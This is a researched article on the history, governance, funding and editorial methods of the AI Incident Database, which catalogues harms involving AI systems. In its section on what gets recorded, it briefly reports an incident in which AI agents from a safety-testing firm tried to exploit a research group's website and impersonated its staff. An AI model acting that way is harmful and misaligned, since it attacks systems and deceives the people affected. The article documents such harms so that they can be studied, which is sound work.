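# The AI Incident Database and the people who founded and run it

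## How did the AI Incident Database begin, and how did it become independent?

The AI Incident Database is a website that catalogues harms and near harms involving AI systems, such as a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian or a face recognition match that gets an innocent person arrested. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to admit it. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the work in 2018. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, opened the database to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small nonprofit, has run it since 2022. In September 2026, the newest incident number on the site's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697.

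Incident 72, "Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest", is a typical entry. It contains 26 reports, the database's term for individual documents, which are usually news articles. One of them, The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017), describes a Palestinian building worker who posted "Good morning" in Arabic with a photo of himself at work. Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post. They released him a few hours later.

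The arrest is one incident with one number, and each further article about it is added under that number as another report. People easily confuse incidents with reports, and the counts differ a great deal. In December 2020 *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the collection at 1,174 articles covering 77 incidents, or about 15 articles for each. A month later The Next Web's *A closer look at the AI Incident Database of machine learning failures* (2021) put the number of incidents at more than 1,000, which was actually the number of reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gave over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, about four for each. Since the launch, incidents had grown roughly tenfold and reports only about two and a half times, so the database's apparent growth rate depends heavily on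 which of the two someone counts.

### A spreadsheet and other people's lists

In 2018 members of the Partnership were discussing an "AI failure taxonomy", a consistent way of classifying AI failures, but they had no collection of failures to classify. McGregor knew of aviation's accident databases and, as McGregor told The Next Web, promised at a Partnership meeting to build one for AI. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, dates the start of the work to late 2018. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, McGregor (2026) described the database's first form as "a humble spreadsheet".

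The Partnership on AI gives a different emphasis in its January 2021 post *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*, writing that the project "sprang directly from the needs of the PAI research community". The two accounts are broadly consistent, since the group ran into the gap and one member set out to fill it.

In the talk, McGregor explained the choice of the word "incident". "Accidents" and "failures" leave out harm that somebody intends, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" or "recalls" are too narrow for a technology with so many uses.

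When the database launched, McGregor, who built it, was a machine-learning architect at Syntiant, a California company that develops chips for running neural networks. McGregor was also technical lead of the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition run by the XPRIZE Foundation. The foundation was a nonprofit member of the Partnership, and McGregor represented it there but did not work for the Partnership. Two members of the Partnership's staff helped. Jingying Yang sponsored the work together with ABOUT ML, a Partnership project on how developers should document machine-learning systems. Christine Custis also played a significant part in the early stages, according to the AI Incident Database's *About* page.

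Several people were already keeping lists of AI failures, including Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain; Patrick Hall of the law firm BNH.ai; Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville; and Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. In *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI's November 2020 launch post, McGregor thanked all four for contributing to the first dataset. The lists had drawbacks for people building products. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) complained that a person with a particular technology in mind had to page through documents full of links, and that each list showed one individual's view of what counted as a failure.

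The new database named the first person to submit a report on each incident and ranked submitters on a leaderboard, on the theory that volunteers work harder when their totals are public. Yampolskiy is credited with Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos to children, and Olsson with Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The lists were not all added at once. An early version of the site's *About* page still included Pownall's repository among the collections awaiting entry.

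The Partnership published its launch post on November 18, 2020. Two days later, McGregor (2020) announced the opening in a mailing list message titled *AI Incident Database* and asked readers to send in whatever was missing.

### Aviation records and a list of software flaws

McGregor's 2020 paper is the founding document of the database's design. It borrows from two older systems.

The first is the accident and incident database of US aviation. It covers both accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, and incidents, which substantially raise the risk of either. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them while they fight it. Users can filter the records by location, weather, type of aircraft or phase of flight, and search the full text of the narratives. McGregor adopted the filters, the text search and the interest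 in near misses. The paper's argument for copying aviation is that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, in part because the industry examines its own failures. The figure comes from an aviation blog and reflects decades of improvement in safety systems and training, so it cannot show how much the record-keeping contributed.

The other model is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, a public list of software flaws. CVE gives each disclosed flaw one number that people in every industry can use to refer to it. In 2020 the list held 141,076 entries. CVE does little more than identify the flaws, and other groups build on its numbers, for instance by scoring each flaw's severity. The AI Incident Database followed CVE in numbering each incident, covering all industries, and having one body assign the numbers while others interpret the incidents.

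The AI Incident Database had no equivalent of aviation's expert investigators, who examine crashes and file their findings with the record. Its reports came from the popular, trade and academic press, so an entry could be only as good as the published coverage. AI incidents are also harder to describe in a standard form. Every flight has a phase and an aircraft type, but a system that translates text has hardly any fields in common with one that steers a car. McGregor therefore kept the shared record minimal and let outsiders add their own labels and pages.

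McGregor described four kinds of user for the database, including product managers, engineers and researchers. A product manager planning a recommender system for children would find the YouTube Kids case and write requirements to avoid a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car would find incident 36, in which a system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and would add similar images to the safety tests. Researchers could count incidents across a whole field; a search for "policing" at the time returned 14 incidents.

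The fourth user is a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and gets 40 reports, some of them about the "good morning" arrest. McGregor wrote that the officer would learn from the reports that no technical fix can rule out such a mistake, but that there are ways to reduce the risk, such as clearly labelling the text as a machine translation.

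It is a good example, and the reports under incident 72 include details that McGregor doesn't use. The Alternative Daily mentions that Facebook displayed its automatic translations with an option to view the original, but the police acted without anyone who could read it. Labeling a translation this way may offer little protection when the reader doesn't know the original language and has the power to arrest people.

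These users were imagined, since the database had not yet opened. As evidence of real demand, McGregor cited requests to collaborate that had arrived before publication from "Big 4" accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, research institutes and individual academics. McGregor also expected the collection to influence people who would rather not know about bad outcomes, arguing that once somebody has listed and shared them, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms".

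### Why the database gave no verdicts

Technology companies fund the Partnership, and its board in 2020 was split between corporate members and nonprofit civil society groups. McGregor said that, as a result, the Partnership found it hard to tell anyone what they ought to do. In 2018, for example, Google released a set of images and a competition meant to reduce bias in software that classifies pictures. One of the Partnership's working groups briefly considered endorsing the effort but could not, because members disagreed about whether anybody should be improving computer vision for use on people at all.

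Judging incidents would have raised the same problem. People disagreed about how much technology and human factors were each to blame for the Boeing crashes, and many AI incidents involve products from companies that might be members of the Partnership. McGregor designed the database so that the Partnership would not have to rule on such questions.

At first, incidents had numbers but no titles. McGregor explained that descriptions change as facts come out, and that companies and nonprofits would have struggled to agree on the wording. With only a number, nobody had to endorse a particular account of what happened. Under each number, readers found several reports with different points of view; incident 3 began with 18. Having more reports also made an incident easier to find, because they contained more of the words someone might search for.

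The database left classification, which would have caused the most disagreement, to outside groups. Each taxonomy is a set of labels with an owner. In McGregor's mock-up, a fairness group applies tags such as "RacialBias" and a business consultancy applies tags such as "Policing". Each tag carries its owner's prefix, so users can see who applied it and can filter by both sets at once. The common record holds only what McGregor called objective facts, such as a report's author, its publication date and the date of the incident.

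Hopes for agreement seem to have faded between drafts. The 2020 text said that exposure to opposing views lets both sides "incrementally iterate and find common ground". McGregor (2021) dropped that sentence and the Google story from the conference version of *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. McGregor now described members' views as often "in diametric opposition", did not expect them to converge, and gave taxonomy owners no duty to reach a consensus. At most, McGregor hoped that users would gain a fuller understanding of an incident's effects.

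The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, supplied the first complete taxonomy in July 2021, and its students applied the labels to every incident in the database. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) restated the principle that the database has no "canonical source of truth" and that neither the Partnership nor the editors should be the main scholars of its contents.

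Although the database withheld judgement on each case, its collection was still skewed by who submitted incidents. In the same post, McGregor acknowledged that people at the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of the original data, a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft ranked among the companies with the most incidents. Even so, more than half of the incidents involved much smaller organisations. Submitters also came mostly from the English-speaking world.

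The AI Incident Database later dropped its rule against titles, and its editors now express doubt in the wording of the titles. A recent one on the home page is about a medical transcription tool that "Reportedly Added False Psychedelic-Mushroom Use Claim" to an Australian patient's record.

### From the Partnership to the Collaborative

A year after the launch, in *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, McGregor (2021) compared the database with its two models, CVE and the aviation records, and found it far behind. Decades of public and private investment had given them extensive software, established processes, and ties to their communities and authorities. McGregor asked for an oversight body of experts, a taxonomy with more technical depth, and help finding the many incidents missing from the database. McGregor did not suggest leaving the Partnership in the essay.

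On March 29, 2022, the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022) announced in *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* that the database had formed a new organisation and was hiring with "a 5x expansion of funding". It gave no sums. It sought web developers and people who knew how to reduce the harm from AI incidents. All of them would work remotely on open-source code at market wages. Applicants had to name the most annoying thing about the database and describe how they would change it.

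Neither the hiring call nor any of the posts that cover the move or look back on it explains why the project left the Partnership. McGregor wrote in 2026 only of building the database "first with the help of the Partnership on AI" and later through the organisation "we founded to steward the work". McGregor adds that the name "Collaborative" was meant to show that the database was never supposed to be a solo effort. The Partnership's own page for the project, *AI Incident Database*, lists two posts, from November 2020 and January 2021, both more than a year before the move. The Collaborative's current *About* page refers readers to a founding report for details of its governance.

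The separation left the catalogue intact. The 2020 paper had already cited incidents at the database's own web address, and the "good morning" arrest is still incident 72. McGregor, the founder, stayed on as editor.

The Collaborative held its first all-staff meeting by video on July 12, 2022. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) described seven full-time and part-time staff, who joined from California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. Four were web or interface engineers, and Khoa Lam was the database editor. Neama Dadkhahnikoo, a longtime volunteer on the database, became executive director, also as a volunteer. One of the team's first jobs was to machine-translate the incidents into other languages, which McGregor had promised a year earlier, when the site was only in English. The staff also planned software to monitor the news for possible new incidents and match them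 to existing ones. By December, users could subscribe to a single incident, to a company or other party connected with an incident, or to every new report, according to *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments* (McGregor, 2022), a message to the project's mailing list.

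## Who has run the Responsible AI Collaborative, and who pays for it?

The Responsible AI Collaborative has a board of three voting members. An early version of the AI Incident Database's *About* page, from 2022 or 2023, lists Helen Toner, Patrick Hall and Sean McGregor as the voting members. Neama Dadkhahnikoo and Kit Harris sat on the board without a vote. By 2026 only Hall was left, and Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond held the other two voting seats.

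### The board, then and now

Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown group that created the database's first complete taxonomy, and oversaw that work. Before that, Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, which became one of the Collaborative's funders. Toner also sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until November 2023, so for a while one of the three people with a vote at the Collaborative was also a director of a company whose products the database covers. Toner's biography on the current *About* page still lists the OpenAI seat as current.

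Hall led work on responsible AI at the software firm H2O.ai, including one of the first commercial products for explaining a machine-learning model's decisions, and then co-founded the law firm BNH.ai. Hall now teaches at George Washington University's business school and does research that supports the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). While on the early board, Hall was the leading contributor of incident reports. McGregor, who had recently left the chip company Syntiant to work full time on the assurance of AI systems, maintained and edited the database as a volunteer.

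Harris, a former credit derivatives trader at J.P. Morgan, investigated grants for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and was the Collaborative's contact there. According to the current page, Harris gave strategic advice as a "grant advisor", so the observer's seat probably came with money that Longview had helped to arrange.

Frase and Hammond joined later. Frase heads Veraitech, advises Virginia Tech's National Security Institute on testing AI, and has worked in defence, intelligence and financial crime analysis. Frase has also contributed to frameworks for incident reporting and wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents* with McGregor and three others, according to ML Anthology's *Mcgregor, Sean*. Hammond co-founded Narrative Science, which Salesforce later bought, and is a computer scientist at Northwestern University. Hammond founded the Center for Advancing Safety in Machine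 Intelligence there with money from Underwriters Laboratories, the product-safety organisation, and is developing a project based on case studies of incidents.

These changes separated the board somewhat from the daily work. McGregor used to vote on the organisation's affairs while also deciding which incidents to admit. In 2026 neither of the database's two editors has a vote. Those involved still have close ties, since Frase writes papers with people whose work the board oversees.

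### Three executive directors

Dadkhahnikoo, the volunteer who became the first executive director in 2022, was responsible for both the organisation and its product, according to Schwartz. Dadkhahnikoo's paid job was as a product manager at Google Cloud for Vertex AI, a platform for building machine-learning systems. Before that, Dadkhahnikoo was director of AI and data operations at the XPRIZE Foundation, where McGregor had also worked. A Google employee was therefore running the organisation behind a database in which Google was among the companies with the most incidents, but Dadkhahnikoo had no vote on the board and was not one of the database's editors.

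Scott Allen Cambo came next. The current *About* page lists Cambo as a former executive director but gives no dates, and other documents give only a rough range. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the group's tax filings for 2022 and 2023, lists Dadkhahnikoo as executive director and McGregor as president. McGregor had the top job by the time of a biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which also calls McGregor the co-founder of a "stealth AI safety non-profit". That nonprofit is almost certainly the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which launched publicly in January 2026. If so, the biography was written before the launch, and Cambo probably served at some point between 2023 and 2025.

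The AI Incident Database lists McGregor as executive director and, alongside Toner, as an emeritus board member. Emeritus status honours distinguished service, and people who have it "hold no governance position within the organization". McGregor, the founder, therefore runs the Collaborative and answers to its board but no longer has a vote on it.

### One editor, half the records

Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has a doctorate in English and teaches in Georgetown University's English department. Atherton's interests include how genre and narrative frame an event, which is useful because the editing job is largely reading news stories. Atherton was lead co-author of a glossary of more than 500 terms for trustworthy AI, developed with NIST, and co-edits a collection of machine-learning resources through Hall Research.

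McGregor is the only other current incident editor. Khoa Lam and Kate Perkins have served as data editors. Zachary Arnold of the Georgetown center contributed significantly to the criteria for what counts as an incident.

In July 2026 the site's leaderboard credited Atherton with 3,336 reports, anonymous submitters with 934, and Lam with 417. McGregor had put the total at 6,173 reports in May, so Atherton's share was about 54%, or slightly less if the total grew before July. Atherton had also contributed 902 new incidents, about 53% of the 1,697 incident numbers the database had reached by September.

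In the closing credits of the May talk, McGregor named Atherton alone as the editing team. Having one person do so much helps keep standards consistent from case to case, but it also makes the database fragile. If Atherton fell ill or took another job, the number of new entries could drop sharply, and someone looking at a chart of incidents over time might think AI had become safer. Atherton's choice of what to read also affects which harms get in, just as the Partnership's members influenced the first dataset. McGregor could check Atherton's judgement, but has several other jobs.

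### The Digital Safety Research Institute

In February 2024 the board announced in the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) that the Digital Safety Research Institute would take over development of the Collaborative's software, while the Collaborative remained "the steward of the data". The institute belongs to UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, and it planned to use the database in its own research on AI assessment and consumer safety. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* describes the division of work in the same terms.

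The two organisations were already close. McGregor had helped start the institute and was a director there. Hammond's center at Northwestern, which the announcement names as one of the Collaborative's partners, had also received money from Underwriters Laboratories. The four web and interface engineers on the Collaborative's first staff list now appear on the *About* page as affiliates of the institute. So the arrangement moved most of the original technical team from the Collaborative to the institute. The Collaborative kept charge of the records, and because the code is open source, other programmers could take over its development if the institute stopped.

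It is unclear whether the institute still does this work. In July 2026 the *About* page still credited it with "substantial support" and listed McGregor as one of its directors. But the page also still lists Toner on OpenAI's board, so it is weak evidence of the institute's current role. McGregor's more recent biographies don't mention a current post there, and in January 2026 McGregor asked donors and sponsors to help pay for maintaining the code. Either the institute has cut back or its support no longer covers the whole cost.

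### McGregor's other posts

Sean McGregor's profile on the site of MIT's AI risk project, which McGregor advises, lists two roles besides the one at the Collaborative. McGregor is co-founder and lead research engineer of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and leads a group developing benchmarks for AI agents at MLCommons, an industry consortium. McGregor is also a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center and, like Frase, belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts.

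AVERI is a nonprofit think tank that wants outside auditors to check the safety and security claims of the companies building the most advanced AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2025 and announced it on January 15, 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to make outside audits of this kind "effective and universal".

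McGregor's interest in audits predates AVERI. The early board biography mentions a plan to make AI safer through audits and insurance, and the Berkman Klein biography describes an interest in "building the capacity to insure" AI risks. Auditors and insurers both need records of what has gone wrong, so running the database complements the audit work. The audit work also gives the database's director a professional stake in one kind of remedy for the harms the database records.

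### Grants, and accounts that show nothing

The largest grant on record came from the Waking Up Foundation, whose president is the author and podcaster Sam Harris. The foundation's 2022 tax filing shows a payment of $550,000 to the Collaborative for maintaining the database. The data site Siviq reproduces the filing under the foundation's former name, Project Reason, and Grantable's *Waking up Foundation* lists the same tax number under the new name. The grant was the largest of ten the foundation made that year and accounted for 31% of its giving. Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* lists the grant twice, but the filing contains only one payment. The money probably paid for much of the hiring in 2022, though the filing doesn't give the month of the payment.

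The foundation did not repeat the grant. None of the nine grants listed in its Siviq filing for 2023 went to the Collaborative, nor did any of its five grants for 2024. It still funded AI work in 2024, giving $300,000 to a group working to reduce extreme AI risks.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant in February 2023, also for maintaining the database, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The Mozilla Foundation chose the Collaborative for its technology fund's 2023 cohort, which focused on tools for auditing AI. Each of the eight projects got $50,000, according to Jayasuriya's *What's Ahead* (2024).

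Mozilla's award was for a new project, in which the Collaborative proposed to build open risk checklists from the database's code and records. Auditors often begin with a checklist of what could go wrong, and Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI* explains that commercial firms were keeping theirs confidential. The site's menu linked to "Risk Checklists" in 2024 but no longer did by 2026.

These three grants total $700,000, yet Cause IQ reports no revenue, expenses or employees for the Collaborative in 2023. The Collaborative explains in its description of its programmes, which Granted AI repeats, that "all expenses are reported via our fiscal sponsor the Players Philanthropy Fund". A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations and pays bills for another project. The arrangement is common and legal, and saves a small group a lot of administration.

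The use of a sponsor makes the Collaborative's finances hard to follow. The organisation is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and files the version of the annual return meant for private foundations. Its *About* page links to a return and to its application for tax exemption, but the returns for these years don't show how much was spent on editors, engineers or servers. They list zeros beside Dadkhahnikoo's and McGregor's names, but either could still have been paid through the sponsor, because those payments would not appear there.

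### Sponsors from the compliance industry

McGregor (2026) reported in *Funding the AIID* that hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In November alone, the site had sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database. McGregor wondered whether some of the visitors were AI agents.

McGregor still hoped that philanthropies would pay to extend the database's impact, but did not think their money was well suited to maintenance, and invited readers to get in touch "if we are wrong". The history of the grants partly supports this view. Two funders did pay for maintenance, but the larger grant was not renewed in either of the next two years, and a database needs editors and servers every month. McGregor looked for lasting income from the governance, risk and compliance industry, which sells software and advice to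 help companies manage risks and follow rules. Companies in that industry were already buying advertisements on Google searches for the database's address, so McGregor suggested that they sponsor it directly.

The appeal announced a one-year trial with a limited number of sponsors, led by Trustible, which makes software for AI governance. McGregor offered sponsors "direct input into the development of the database", early and guaranteed access to incident data, and joint branding. Trustible (2026) announced that its customers would be able to read the incident reports inside its product and get alerts when a new incident involved a model, vendor or use like their own. The partnership also includes joint research, with published findings. Neither announcement gives the sponsorship amount.

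This conflict of interest differs from the one at the Partnership on AI, whose members might have preferred to keep their own failures quiet. A compliance company gains when AI looks dangerous enough for its customers to spend money on precautions. McGregor was frank about the connection, and welcomed Trustible's product as an answer to the question "why spend money on AI governance?" A sponsor might therefore want the database to admit more incidents or describe them more alarmingly. It might also want gentler treatment for a customer involved in an incident.

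Trustible promised to have no role in editorial decisions, including which incidents the database logs and how the editors evaluate them. Its co-founder Andrew Gamino-Cheong added that the Collaborative's credibility depends on keeping editorial control in-house. This promise is compatible with the offer of "direct input" if sponsors only suggest software features or data formats, but the two are harder to reconcile if sponsors help choose the categories for labelling incidents, because the categories affect what users find and count.

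In August 2026, *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) described on the database's blog how Trustible matches incidents to its customers' AI systems. Anastassia Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning. The post discloses the sponsorship and says that Trustible did not pay for the article and that the blog never accepts paid ones. It also warns that incidents which attract no press or academic attention tend to be missing, so a customer with no matches may still be at risk. Even so, the database's two editors co-wrote a favourable account of a sponsor's product for the database's own site. Trustible's promise covers the incident records but not the blog.

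## How do the editors decide what to record, and what can the records show?

Trustible sponsors the database but leaves decisions about incidents to the two editors, who publish the rules they follow. The current version of these rules, dated October 1, 2026, is Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026).

### From web form to incident number

One of the guide's examples is an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated legal errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in April 2026. To add the motion to the database, someone who had read an article about it would fill in a web form with the article's address, title, authors, dates and full text. They would also choose whether to submit it as an incident or as an "issue", the database's word for a harm that hasn't happened yet.

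An editor then searches the existing records for the same event. If the motion is already there, the article becomes another report under its number, as would a later story about a sanction or an apology. If the motion is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and records who built the AI system, who used it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. The incident's date is April 9, when the firm filed the motion, not when the press found out. If no source names the AI tool, the editor must not guess who made it.

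The working definition of an incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that a source makes the claim and the editors have not ruled on it. They want at least one source that supports the essential facts, but they don't investigate. They keep words such as "reportedly" in a title even after a settlement if the company admits nothing, but they can state a violation directly if a court has found one. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they can reclassify the record or remove it.

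A near harm is an event that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that counts as a near harm, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. This rule keeps routine events out, but it also means the records can't show how often built-in safeguards work.

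Editors consider AI "implicated" unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. AI need not be the only cause, so the "good morning" arrest qualifies even though the police could have prevented it by asking an Arabic speaker. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme does not qualify if a failure of ordinary access controls caused it. Editors also exclude mere inconvenience, so a chatbot outage does not qualify unless it causes something worse, however many users complain.

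McGregor's choice of the word "incident" over narrower terms fits this broad definition. "Misuse", for instance, would cover the many scams in the collection but not the bankruptcy motion, where a tool made mistakes while someone was using it for its intended purpose.

### Issues and variants

By 2022 the editors had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category for these submissions, the "issue", defined as an alleged harm by an AI system that has not yet occurred or been detected. The OECD calls much the same thing a "hazard", and the editors plan to align the two terms.

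In a blog post with the same title, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) gave examples of stories that were not incidents. One reported that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges with 97% accuracy. Wrongful charges seemed inevitable, but nobody had yet identified one. Another described how slight changes to street signs could fool image recognition, a weakness that no one had exploited.

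In the paper's harder case, the database had received at least nine reports about the use of face recognition on Palestinians at Israeli checkpoints, but none identified a person whom the system had mistaken for someone else. The editors could have treated the surveillance itself as a harm to privacy. However, Palestinians might argue that the soldiers would impose similar harms without the software, in which case the AI would fail the test for being implicated. The editors classified the reports as issues, which kept them in the database without settling that argument.

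If every misidentification at the checkpoints became public, the editors would have the opposite problem of too many incidents to record separately. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the "variant", an incident that has the same causes and involves the same AI systems as one already in the database, and does similar harm. They proposed numbering variants after a decimal point, with a prefix for the database that assigned the number, so that the third variant of the "good morning" arrest would be AIID:72.3. They also hoped that collections of variants would give developers large sets of harmful inputs for safety tests.

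Under the 2026 guide, editors may give a repeated event its own incident number if grouping it with an earlier one would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. The incident count therefore depends partly on how finely the editors divide events.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes four recurring difficulties: unclear timing, repeated harms, harms to society as a whole, and facts that nobody can know. Incident 101, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involves all of them. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations left families with severe financial burdens, and many children went into foster care.

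The incident has no obvious start or end. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, and a family may go on suffering long after the state withdraws its accusation. Under the current rules, editors use the date of the earliest documented harm, which makes the record searchable but puts years of events under a single date.

The editors also chose to record the scandal as one incident rather than a separate incident for each family. A simple count of incidents therefore gives it the same weight as incident 1567, in which a delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter.

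The scandal harmed Dutch society as well as identifiable families, and the government resigned over it. It is much less clear that any individual viewer was harmed in incident 348, in which YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The editors accepted that case as an incident. Under the 2026 guide, however, editors should treat studies of a general pattern as issues if they identify no particular events, so incident 348 might be classified as an issue if someone submitted it today.

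Even with good access, investigators cannot establish some facts. A company may not have kept logs, or its customers may have altered the system. In the Dutch case, investigators would also have to work out which families officials would have accused without the algorithm. Nobody can rerun those decisions, so mandatory reporting would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

### Labels that admit doubt

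The basic record gives editors no systematic way to note such doubts, but two of the taxonomies that outsiders and editors have added do. The second taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that happened from harm that might happen. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two people classify each incident independently, others review their work, and some classifications are randomly checked for quality. Better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate disagreements between annotators, and it often remained hard to tell whether an intangible harm had occurred.

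The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. Annotators record what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong, and mark each answer as "known" or "potential". They include the passage they relied on and their reasoning, so that an expert can later change a "potential" answer to "known" or reject it. The taxonomy suits the bankruptcy motion better than a deepfake scam, because the software used in a scam may have worked as its makers intended.

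This work is slow. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents, but the CSET labels covered 214 of them and the failure labels 188. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a faster approach, in which language models classify the reports using five taxonomies. The group has compared eight models with expert reviewers in a pilot.

### What gets in

In mid-November 2026 the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page was incident 1828. The database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. In incident 1828, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch described three events, which the editors recorded as one incident.

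The database is growing faster than it did last winter. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 new incidents for May to July. An earlier roundup by Atherton (2026) listed 108 for November to January, or 36 a month. Numbers have risen by another 210 since the end of July, or about 60 a month. In December 2022, when the total was slightly over 400, McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to make the curve "soon become vertical". That has not happened, but because one editor adds so many of the entries, the curve may reflect editing capacity as much as harm.

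Of the 148 incidents in the summer roundup, 27 involved scams and impersonation, 25 political influence operations, 19 errors in legal and other formal records, and 18 vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Another 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers. Atherton warned against using these figures to measure how often such harms occurred. Some of the events were years old, including one dated January 2020.

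A researcher's choices can greatly affect a country's total, as happened with Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there, then worked backwards through local coverage to find cases that the foreign press had missed. Judging by their titles, at least 14 of the 25 political incidents came from this search. Kosovo's total is high mainly because an editor paid it more attention, so comparing countries by their totals could wrongly suggest that it had an extraordinary wave of AI propaganda.

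The search was an attempt to correct a known bias. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps an incident must pass through before it enters a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell others, and then the database has to pick up the story. Sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced, English-speaking victims are the most likely to be recorded, while slow and diffuse harms are often missed. For example, a credit-scoring model might penalise people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. If no victim can afford to sue and no journalist investigates, the model may go out of use before anyone identifies the pattern.

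Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, which reinforces the bias. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that, when feasible, they should search local outlets and regulators' notices and use non-English search terms. They also warn researchers that wealthy countries and prominent companies are likely to be overrepresented. The effort seems to have some effect, since three of the five incidents featured on the home page in November came from Slovenia, Japan and Taiwan. But a wider search adds incidents to the database even if they haven't become more common, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

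### Why a rising count does not mean more dangerous AI

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harms people report. If use triples and harm per use halves while the share reported stays the same, the count rises by half even though each use is safer. More press attention can raise the count without any change in use or harm.

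Some evidence suggests that AI use is growing faster than AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reaches that conclusion after extensive checks, but its incident index combines actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits, and is very noisy. The OECD reports that incidents in its own monitor, which draws on news stories, have fallen as a share of all AI news. The decline could mean AI has become safer, or just that journalists are writing more about the business and politics of AI.

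Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, propose a method for separating these factors. It begins with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Analysts then estimate total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. Where possible, they use a figure from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings. Otherwise they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no answer. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true harm can't be lower than the harm already recorded.

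Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together place the question in one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
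| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods makes the results more reliable, because a constant bias cancels out. But the Kosovo search shows that the database's biases can change within a few months, so the argument holds only if analysts also track what the editors were looking for.

### Chatbots and self-harm

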